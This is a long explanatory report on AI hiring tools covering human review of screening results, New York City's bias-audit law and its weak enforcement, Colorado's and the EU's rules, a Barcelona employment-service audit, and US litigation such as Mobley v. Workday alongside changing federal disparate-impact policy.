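| Read every file | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Approve each of the AI's results in 20 seconds | 0 | 5.6 hours |
| Read only the 100 people the AI put forward | 100 | 5 hours |
| Also read the next 100 and a random 100 of the rest | 300 | 15 hours |

Reading only the files of people the AI put forward takes about as little time as quick approval, but it cannot help anyone the software wrongly rejected. Reading 300 files takes 15 hours and still saves 35. The files of the 100 people just below the cut-off are worth reading because these people scored close to those who got interviews, so a small scoring error could have decided the outcome.

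The recruiter reads the random sample to look for larger mistakes among the other 800. Suppose 5% of those applicants, or 40 people, deserved an interview, and the recruiter can recognise them. A random 100 would include about five of them, and the chance of its including none is below 1%. The recruiter could give those five an interview, but the other 35 would still be rejected unless the employer read the remaining 700 files. That would take another 35 hours and bring the total back to 50. The employer would spend that extra time only if the sample showed that the software had failed.

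An employer can also limit the work by reviewing decisions only on request. If 45 of the 900 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need about 11 hours. But this would help only the people who knew about the software and were willing to complain, so it cannot replace a random check.

### Giving reviewers a real chance to disagree

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the tool. For applications near the cut-off, an employer could hide the AI's score until the recruiter has recorded a view, so that the score can't influence the recruiter's first impression. None of these studies tested that order. The recruiters at Jobindex did well after seeing the AI's list first, so being able to look beyond the list may matter more than the order.

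Recruiters also need enough time, and permission to advance a candidate without asking a manager. If an employer judges them by how many files they clear per hour, they have a reason to agree with the software, because disagreeing takes longer. Recruiters who can overrule the software should record each time they do so and why. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out, or limiting exceptions by managers whose exceptions tend to turn out badly.

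Since nobody can see a pattern of bias in a single file, someone must also compare selection rates between groups across many vacancies. That person needs the authority to stop the organization from using the tool, because sending individual files back to a recruiter would not correct the pattern.

An employer can't tell from how often its recruiters agree with the AI whether they are paying attention. Recruiters who agree 98% of the time may have an excellent tool or may not be reading the files. To find out, the employer could mix 20 made-up applications into their ordinary work, each with a clearly wrong recommendation. At three minutes each, this would take one hour. If the recruiters accepted most of those recommendations, the employer would know, without a real applicant having to prove it, that its human review was not working.

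## Do audits, notices and impact assessments protect applicants?

A recruiter who reviews one file at a time cannot see that a tool favours one group. Some lawmakers have therefore required employers to compare results between groups, assess a tool's risks, or tell applicants about the tool. So far these duties have protected few people. New York City has required bias audits since July 2023, but employers largely decide whether the law covers them, and they may keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its requirements to December 2027.

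### How New York City's audit works

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor cannot be someone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

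The city's rules explain the calculation with two invented examples. In the first, a CV-screening tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. Those are selection rates of 48% and 47%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor also calculates ratios for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Black women. With the two ratios for sex, a full audit contains 23.

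The second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Since a score does not select anyone, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. 64.2% of Hispanic applicants and 37.5% of white applicants did, which gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58. That is far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool, though using it might still break other discrimination laws.

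### What the audit leaves out

The audit does not measure validity, so an employer can comply while using a tool that predicts nothing. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The rules allow an auditor to use test data when an employer has too little real data. The researchers found that some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the tool treats people at all.

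The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. After the city council passed the bill in November 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that Alexandra Givens, then head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that it left out disability and age. She said the council had weakened the bill until it effectively required employers only to comply with existing civil rights law. A tool that rejects everyone with a career gap caused by illness could pass the audit if illness is equally common in the groups the auditor compares.

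For tools that give scores, the comparison with the median can miss bias even between men and women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, who worked for an audit company, showed that it ignores how scores are spread above and below that point. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
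|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Got an interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The auditor would report perfect equality even though men were four times as likely to get an interview. An employer can avoid this mistake by calculating the ratio at the cut-off it actually uses.

Missing data make many of the published ratios uncertain. Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In the city's CV example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but it also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing data could change a result. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640 and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250 instead, the ratio would be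 1.27.

On that extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8, which would fail the four-fifths rule. On the more realistic assumption that the people with missing data came from the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% still could be.

An audit may also contain little data from the employer that publishes it. The rules let employers that use the same tool pool their records, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records. Pooling makes sense for a small employer with few applicants, but employers set different pass marks, so a ratio from one company may not hold at another. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from several large companies that seemed to repeat results from the same analysis, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own.

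Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules do not specify whether an audit must cover only the tool, the whole decision process or some part of it. If recruiters follow a tool's advice for men and overrule it for women, an auditor who tests only the tool will miss the difference.

### How many employers comply

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a search by 155 students, who looked for audits and notices in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They found that 18 of 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of manual workers. The students would also have missed any notices that employers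 emailed only after people applied.

Nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it, so these figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and weights all three equally does not. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which protects applicants only if its recruiters treat them more fairly than the tools did.

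The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help an applicant sue, while breaking the city's law costs at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year.

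Low ratios may still be rare, even though 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection had at least one below 0.8. An audit can contain 23 ratios, and if just 3% of all ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about half of such audits would have at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups. In the city's CV example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors are allowed to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but it also makes an audit least likely to protect the smallest groups. In Wright and colleagues' study, employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for Indigenous people.

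New York City did little at first to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints, but operators misrouted 75% of the test complaints that the auditors phoned in to the city's hotline.

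Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and it has made algorithmic decisions one of its early priorities, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Nobody has published a new compliance count since these changes, so the figures from 2023 and 2024 may now be too low.

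### What applicants can do with the information

The drafters of Local Law 144 expected applicants to use the published audit results to avoid biased employers, which would push employers towards fairer tools. Few applicants can do this. The students in Wright and colleagues' study had training and up to 30 minutes per employer, but often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. None of the audits they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

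An applicant who finds and understands a bad result still has few options. Employers must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the city's rules do not require them to provide one, although DLA Piper describes this as a right to opt out. The applicant may have to either accept the tool or not apply. Giving up an application because of a ratio of 0.75 would usually be a poor decision, since the applicant does not know how biased the next employer's recruiters are.

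Published audits could be more useful to researchers and regulators, who can compare many of them. Comparing them would be easier if employers sent their audits to a single public archive in a standard format and kept the old versions, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 audit reports the researchers found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year the tool remains in use.

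### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies look for problems before harm occurred. Its 2024 act required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI, and employers to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. After two years of criticism and a delay, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it, on 14 May. The table draws on an account by the legal blog Byte Back:

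| | 2024 act (repealed) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI that makes an important decision or is a substantial factor in one | Tools that use personal data and have more than a trivial effect on the outcome of an important decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of care, risk programme, impact assessments | None of these, but discrimination laws still apply |
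| Information for applicants | Broad disclosures | Notice before the decision, and an explanation within 30 days if it goes against them |
| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Documentation of risks and assessments | Tool versions and changes, for at least three years |
| If something goes wrong | A legal defence for companies that had managed the risk | 60 days to fix the problem, where possible |
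| Who can enforce it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Businesses had complained that the first act covered too many systems, burdened companies that adopted AI, and left them unsure how to comply. The last complaint has some merit, because an employer can count how many men and women a tool selects but cannot easily know in advance whether a court will think it took reasonable care. SB 26-189 replaces that judgement with tasks an employer can check off, such as sending a notice. It also excludes routine uses like scheduling and advertising, so it does not protect people who never see a job advert because of how an employer targeted it.

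Civil rights advocates have made the opposite case about New York. Gerchick and her colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommended that auditors check for discrimination across more groups and combinations of traits. Givens complained that New York's bill mostly restated existing law. That complaint applies even more strongly to SB 26-189, which keeps the ban on discrimination but no longer requires anyone to check for it.

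The new law is better suited to correcting mistakes about one person than to finding patterns across many applicants. If a tool misreads an applicant's dates of employment and rejects her, she will get an explanation, can correct the dates, and can ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to change the result. But if the tool marks down everyone with a career gap, each explanation may be accurate and still not reveal that most of the people marked down are women. An impact assessment, if done honestly, could have found this pattern before anyone was rejected.

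The 60 days to fix a problem reduce the risk for an employer that makes an honest mistake. They also reduce the incentive to comply early, because a company that waits for a letter from the attorney general may pay no penalty. The law limits this by denying the 60 days to companies that break it knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that read the law and decided to wait would therefore risk a penalty, but the attorney general would have to prove what the employer knew.

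We can't know whether the 2024 act would have prevented much discrimination, because it never applied. New York's experience suggests some caution. Employers there published audits that revealed little about their own hiring, and a company could similarly have met the act's assessment requirement by filling in a template. Still, with the repeal, the United States lost its first broad test of whether such assessments work.

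### Recruitment tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already bans some techniques, such as reading emotions from workers' faces. It classes most other AI used to select applicants, promote or dismiss employees, or monitor their work as high-risk, which means that companies may sell and use it only if they meet certain duties. A tool can escape this category if it performs a narrow administrative task, but not if it builds a profile of a person, as most screening tools do. The main duties fall on both sides of the sale:

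| | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Reduce risks, check training data for bias, write instructions, assess conformity with the Act, register the tool | Inform employees and their representatives if the tool will be used on staff |
| During use | Monitor the tool's performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, supply suitable data, keep logs for at least six months |
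| Towards applicants | Design the tool so that people can oversee and overrule it | Tell them that the tool is in use, and explain its role in an adverse decision if they ask |

The EU's AI Act goes further than New York's law by making the vendor responsible. It requires the company that built a hiring tool to examine the tool's data and document how it works. New York requires the employer to publish an audit of the tool, which the employer probably rents and may be unable to inspect. The Act also covers more than sex and race, because vendors must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

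But the Act gives applicants less information. Employers do not have to publish selection rates, and vendors assess their own compliance for most recruitment tools, without an outside auditor. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a system affects people's rights, but most private employers do not have to. An employer could therefore comply with the Act without calculating an impact ratio for its own applicants.

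None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (Galdón-Clavell, *Applied and Filtered*, 2026). The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that vendors were supposed to follow were not ready and some countries had not appointed regulators. The missing standards are a reasonable ground for delay, since without them vendors would have to guess how much testing is enough. Applicants go 16 months longer without the protection, but they still have their rights under discrimination and data protection law, including the limits on decisions made solely by software.

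When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost the vendor about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. For an employer with 10,000 applicants a year, that is less than €1 per applicant. An employer with 200 would pay €25 to €40 per applicant, which could exceed what the tool saves.

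These estimates cover all kinds of high-risk AI and predate both the final text of the Act and today's language models. Real costs could be much higher for a vendor whose tool keeps changing, because the vendor has to repeat tests and update documents. No one can check the estimates against real spending until companies start to comply.

### What a wider audit can detect

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, shows how much an auditor can find by looking past the overall result. To find candidates for employers, the service's analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the profiles it returns. Employers then decide whom to hire. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

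At first sight the system looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. But when Galdón-Clavell compared how often men and women reached the shortlist for different kinds of jobs, large gaps appeared:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays less than €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
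| Pays €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Pays more than €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women were as likely as men to be considered for part-time and badly paid work, but less likely to be considered for better jobs. Counting hires cannot reveal this, because a part-time cleaning job and a full-time engineering job each count as one hire. The vacancies matched to women also had a lower average minimum salary, at €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. This difference persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's choice of industry does not fully explain it.

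The gap between men and women also varied with age. It was small among people aged 16 to 25, with a ratio of 0.94, and largest among those aged 46 to 55, at 0.77. An auditor who looked at age alone would have missed this gap, because people aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. New York's audit combines sex with race but not with age or pay, so it would not have shown either of these patterns.

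Some of the most striking results are the least certain. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service might have excluded older people, or someone might have removed their records when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist less than a third as often as men, but only 285 records were for non-binary candidates. Spanish candidates did better than foreigners, but the data did not show who spoke the language or had recognised qualifications.

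The records also lacked data on skills and work experience, which weakens even the results for men and women. If the men in these records had more experience in well-paid jobs, some of the gap would reflect qualifications and not unfair treatment. The gaps by pay and working hours are unlikely to be due to chance, because the samples are so large. Galdón-Clavell runs the company that carried out the audit and so has a commercial interest in wider and more frequent audits, but the figures are still a good reason to check more than one total.

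A single audit can also mislead because a service's results can change. In 2017 men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, but by 2022 the gap was 1.3 points. Meanwhile, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both rates would by itself have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. It is unclear from the records whether the gap narrowed further because of fairer treatment or because of changes in who was competing for which jobs.

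Even this audit could not identify who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the service kept no record of the filters and search terms they used, the people the platform left out or the reasons for rejecting anyone. The vendor did not reveal how its ranking worked. The software, the analysts and the mix of candidates could each have contributed. If the service had saved every search and its results, an auditor could have checked whether an analyst's filter, the platform's ranking or the analyst's choice of shortlist excluded women. Keeping such logs costs little, but an employer has to start before it suspects a problem because it cannot recreate the searches afterwards.

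## Who is liable when a tool screens people out unfairly?

In the United States, an employer can be liable for a screening tool that unfairly excludes one group even if it never meant to discriminate, and the vendor may be liable too. The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in 2023, and no court has yet found Workday's software discriminatory. The federal government now opposes the legal theory applicants mainly rely on, so enforcement depends on private lawsuits and the states.

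### How liability changes the employer's calculation

Audits and human reviews cost an employer money every year, while liability costs it nothing unless somebody sues. How much liability influences an employer therefore depends on how likely a lawsuit is and how much the employer could lose. As an invented example, suppose a tool saves $50,000 a year, and the employer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $2 million lawsuit over it. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, so the tool is barely worth using. If a $20,000 study helps the employer fix the tool and cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls by $30,000 a year, which is more than the study cost. The employer in this example has a financial reason to test its tool even if no law requires a test.

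If the chance of losing were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be $2,000 and the study would be a waste of money. The real chance may well be low. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters article, reports little litigation so far over employers' use of these tools. Experts said this was partly because applicants did not know that an employer had used AI.

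Making vendors liable could strengthen the incentive to test tools for unfairness, because a vendor can test a tool once for all its customers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), so a $1 million test would cost about $87 per customer. But a vendor does not control how each employer sets up the tool, so it could be sued over its customers' choices.

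### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The main US law on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts how the Supreme Court extended it to unintended harm in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

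1. Applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. In the earlier example, an AI tool gave group B 15 of 100 interview places, when its share of applicants would have given it 30. Chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 1,000 times. The applicants must also show that the tool caused it, and not, for instance, a recruiter who altered the shortlist.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The best evidence would be a study showing that people with higher scores did better work.
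3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. This might be a retrained version of the tool that predicts performance equally well and gives group B 24 places.

The four-fifths rule is relevant only to the first step. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.41 may be acting lawfully if the tool predicts performance well and nobody can find a fairer one that does the same, but should lose if the tool predicts nothing. A court therefore has to consider accuracy as well as selection rates.

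### The claim against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected for all of them. One job had the same requirements as work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor. For another, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

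In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not given facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to exclude anyone, which is different from knowing about a disparity.

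Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not apply to it because it only sold software. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, since such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the law's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had argued for this view, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

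Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable because it takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin also described a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using its tool would not know, so without agent liability it seemed nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

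This reasoning fills a gap, but many tools fall between a spreadsheet and an independent recruiter. Mobley's rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software made the decision, but the software might have been applying a yes/no question that the employer had chosen. In that case Workday would be like the spreadsheet company, and only the employer could be liable.

Lin thought that more than 100 rejections by different employers could suggest bias, since the one thing they had in common was Workday. But the rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because only three in 100 applications reach an interview, according to Greenhouse. If every application had that chance, about 5% of people who sent 100 would get no interviews even without discrimination. A well-qualified applicant should do better than average, but proving disparate impact requires comparing many applicants.

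### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

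This test was easy to pass because Lin asked only whether the applicants had plausibly described a shared policy, and passing it meant only that others would receive a notice about the case. Workday said its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the definition would exclude many of them and that the size of an alleged wrong was no reason to keep people from hearing about it.

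Two rulings in 2026 let most of the case proceed. On 6 March, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants, unlike existing employees, could not bring disparate-impact claims about age. She also dismissed claims under California law by people who lived outside the state, but let them refile with more facts. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing, an employment lawyer, thought the ruling changed little.

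They succeeded on 22 June. Lin held that California law could protect applicants in other states because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday called the claims false and said its technology looks only at job qualifications.

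More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to split up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the vast majority of them. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. People have to sign up for a collective action like the age claim, but a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Workday says the proposed classes could include millions of people.

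As Bot Mutiny describes the filings, Workday's objections concern the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The three features at issue come from two companies, and each employer decides whether to turn them on. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. We would expect this if the software made no difference, or if most applications fail everywhere. To tell these apart, an expert would have to compare success rates by age with and without the software. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records do not contain it. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age.

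Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the tools discriminate. Her decision could still determine how much the law deters vendors. If Workday wins on the age claim, the people who joined would have to sue individually, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Few rejected applicants could afford the experts needed to analyse the software.

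### Treating an AI score as a consumer report

Applicants in another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, are pursuing a legal theory that does not require them to prove discrimination. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the case tests whether companies that score applicants have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This federal law covers credit reports and reports on a person's character or other personal traits that employers use in hiring.

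If an AI score counts as such a report, the employer must tell applicants about it and get their written permission beforehand. Before rejecting someone because of the score, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The vendor that produces the score must take reasonable steps to make it accurate and must let people dispute mistakes. An employer or vendor could therefore break the law by keeping a score secret, even if the score is fair. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 per person even if nobody can prove a loss, so 10,000 applicants could be owed $1 million to $10 million.

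The theory is stronger for a vendor that collects information about people and sells assessments of them to many employers, because such a vendor resembles a credit agency. Pymetrics, for example, reused applicants' game results for other jobs. The theory is weaker for software that an employer runs on the CVs it receives. A win for the applicants would help people correct errors, as Colorado's new law does, but it would not stop an employer from using accurate reports, even if doing so excludes one group more than another.

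### The federal government changes its position

While these cases continued, the federal government withdrew its support for disparate-impact claims. After an executive order in 2025, the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using the theory in their own enforcement. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact were unconstitutional.

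The opinion mainly targets the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. They contain the four-fifths rule and explain how an employer can validate a test, meaning show that it is related to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel did not say that all disparate-impact liability must end. It proposed a much narrower reading of the three steps:

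| Step | The 1978 guidelines | The 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer looks for the part of its process that produces the disparity | Applicants must identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity |
| Business necessity | The employer validates the practice, usually with a detailed study | The practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose |
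| Alternative | The employer looks for suitable alternatives as part of its study | Applicants must prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost |

Under this reading, aptitude tests, background checks and the like count as job-related from the start, and only arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job can lead to liability. A tool that compares CVs with a job advert has an obvious link to the job, so an employer would rarely have to show that its scores predict anything. Applicants might do better at the third step than they could when challenging older methods, because retraining a model can cost little.

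The government argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and discarded the results because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

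The opinion does not address age discrimination, which falls under a separate law and does not raise the same constitutional problem, so it does not directly affect the 15,000 people in the age claim against Workday. The plaintiffs' federal race and sex claims are more vulnerable if judges adopt the government's reasoning.

### What the EEOC has rescinded and what remains

The EEOC had not finalized its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines as of the latest report. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the agency's target dates as November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, a step before publication. A separate plan to end the guidelines' record-keeping duties is at an earlier stage and needs public comment.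 The EEOC has said its rescission would not affect how the other agencies apply the guidelines.

Other changes have moved faster. In July the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. In October it voted to drop its 2012 advice on screening people with criminal records, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports in which employers with at least 100 workers break down their workforce by race and sex. The agency has used these reports to set priorities and guide investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show directly whether a screening tool is biased, but they can suggest where to look. Employers spend an estimated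 $273 million a year on them.

None of this changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Applicants can still sue, and the opinion does not bind judges, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the firm expects defendants to make the opinion's arguments in court, and the Supreme Court could use one of those cases to reconsider *Griggs*.

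State law also still applies, and some states are adding to it. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Lin's June ruling may have a wider effect, because it lets people across the country use California law against a vendor based in California.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters of the opinion believe the doctrine causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent, because employers may find it cheaper to hire by quota than to defend a good test. The Office of Legal Counsel says that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, and that the guidelines list 34 essential items for documenting just one kind of validation study. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a Justice Department press release that businesses would now be able to hire based on performance.

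Some evidence supports the first part of this complaint. When an employer is very selective, even a small difference in average scores between groups can break the four-fifths rule. Many useful tests would fail, and a small employer has too few hires to prove that its test works. It could rely on a vendor's study, but the results might not apply to its own jobs.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the doctrine as a check on whether a screening method measures what the job requires. She argues that AI can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot adequately explain. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, said the proposal to end workforce reports would weaken the agency's ability to protect workers.

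Burrows's argument is particularly strong for AI, because a tool can look relevant to a job and still predict almost nothing. On the best current estimates, an unstructured interview has less than half the validity of a structured one, yet both seem job-related. The usual reading of business necessity gives employers a reason to find out whether their tools predict job performance. The narrower reading removes much of that reason, so employers could keep methods that are bad for both them and applicants. A simpler standard of proof for small employers would address the complaint about paperwork without accepting every plausible method.

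### The risks of testing and of not testing

The employer whose tool gave group B 15 interviews now faces a legal risk whatever it does:

| Employer's choice | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| Never test the tool | Has no evidence to defend it if applicants sue |
| Test it and change nothing | Creates a record that helps applicants prove the disparity |
| Test it and use a lower cut-off for group B | Commits disparate treatment |
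| Test it and adopt a fairer method for everyone | Someone may claim that race or sex was the motive |

The last and newest risk is that an employer could face a claim for either adopting or rejecting an equally good, less discriminatory alternative that it discovers. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance, but it also says that refusing such an alternative can be strong evidence of discrimination. The safest course is to choose a method because it predicts performance better, and to do so before seeing which applicants would gain or lose, unlike New Haven, which acted only after it had the exam results.

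Some employers have responded by checking less for disparities. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). Missing data can help a defendant, as Workday's argument about age shows. But an employer that keeps no data loses the evidence that its tool works, and applicants may still be able to estimate the disparity from names or graduation years.

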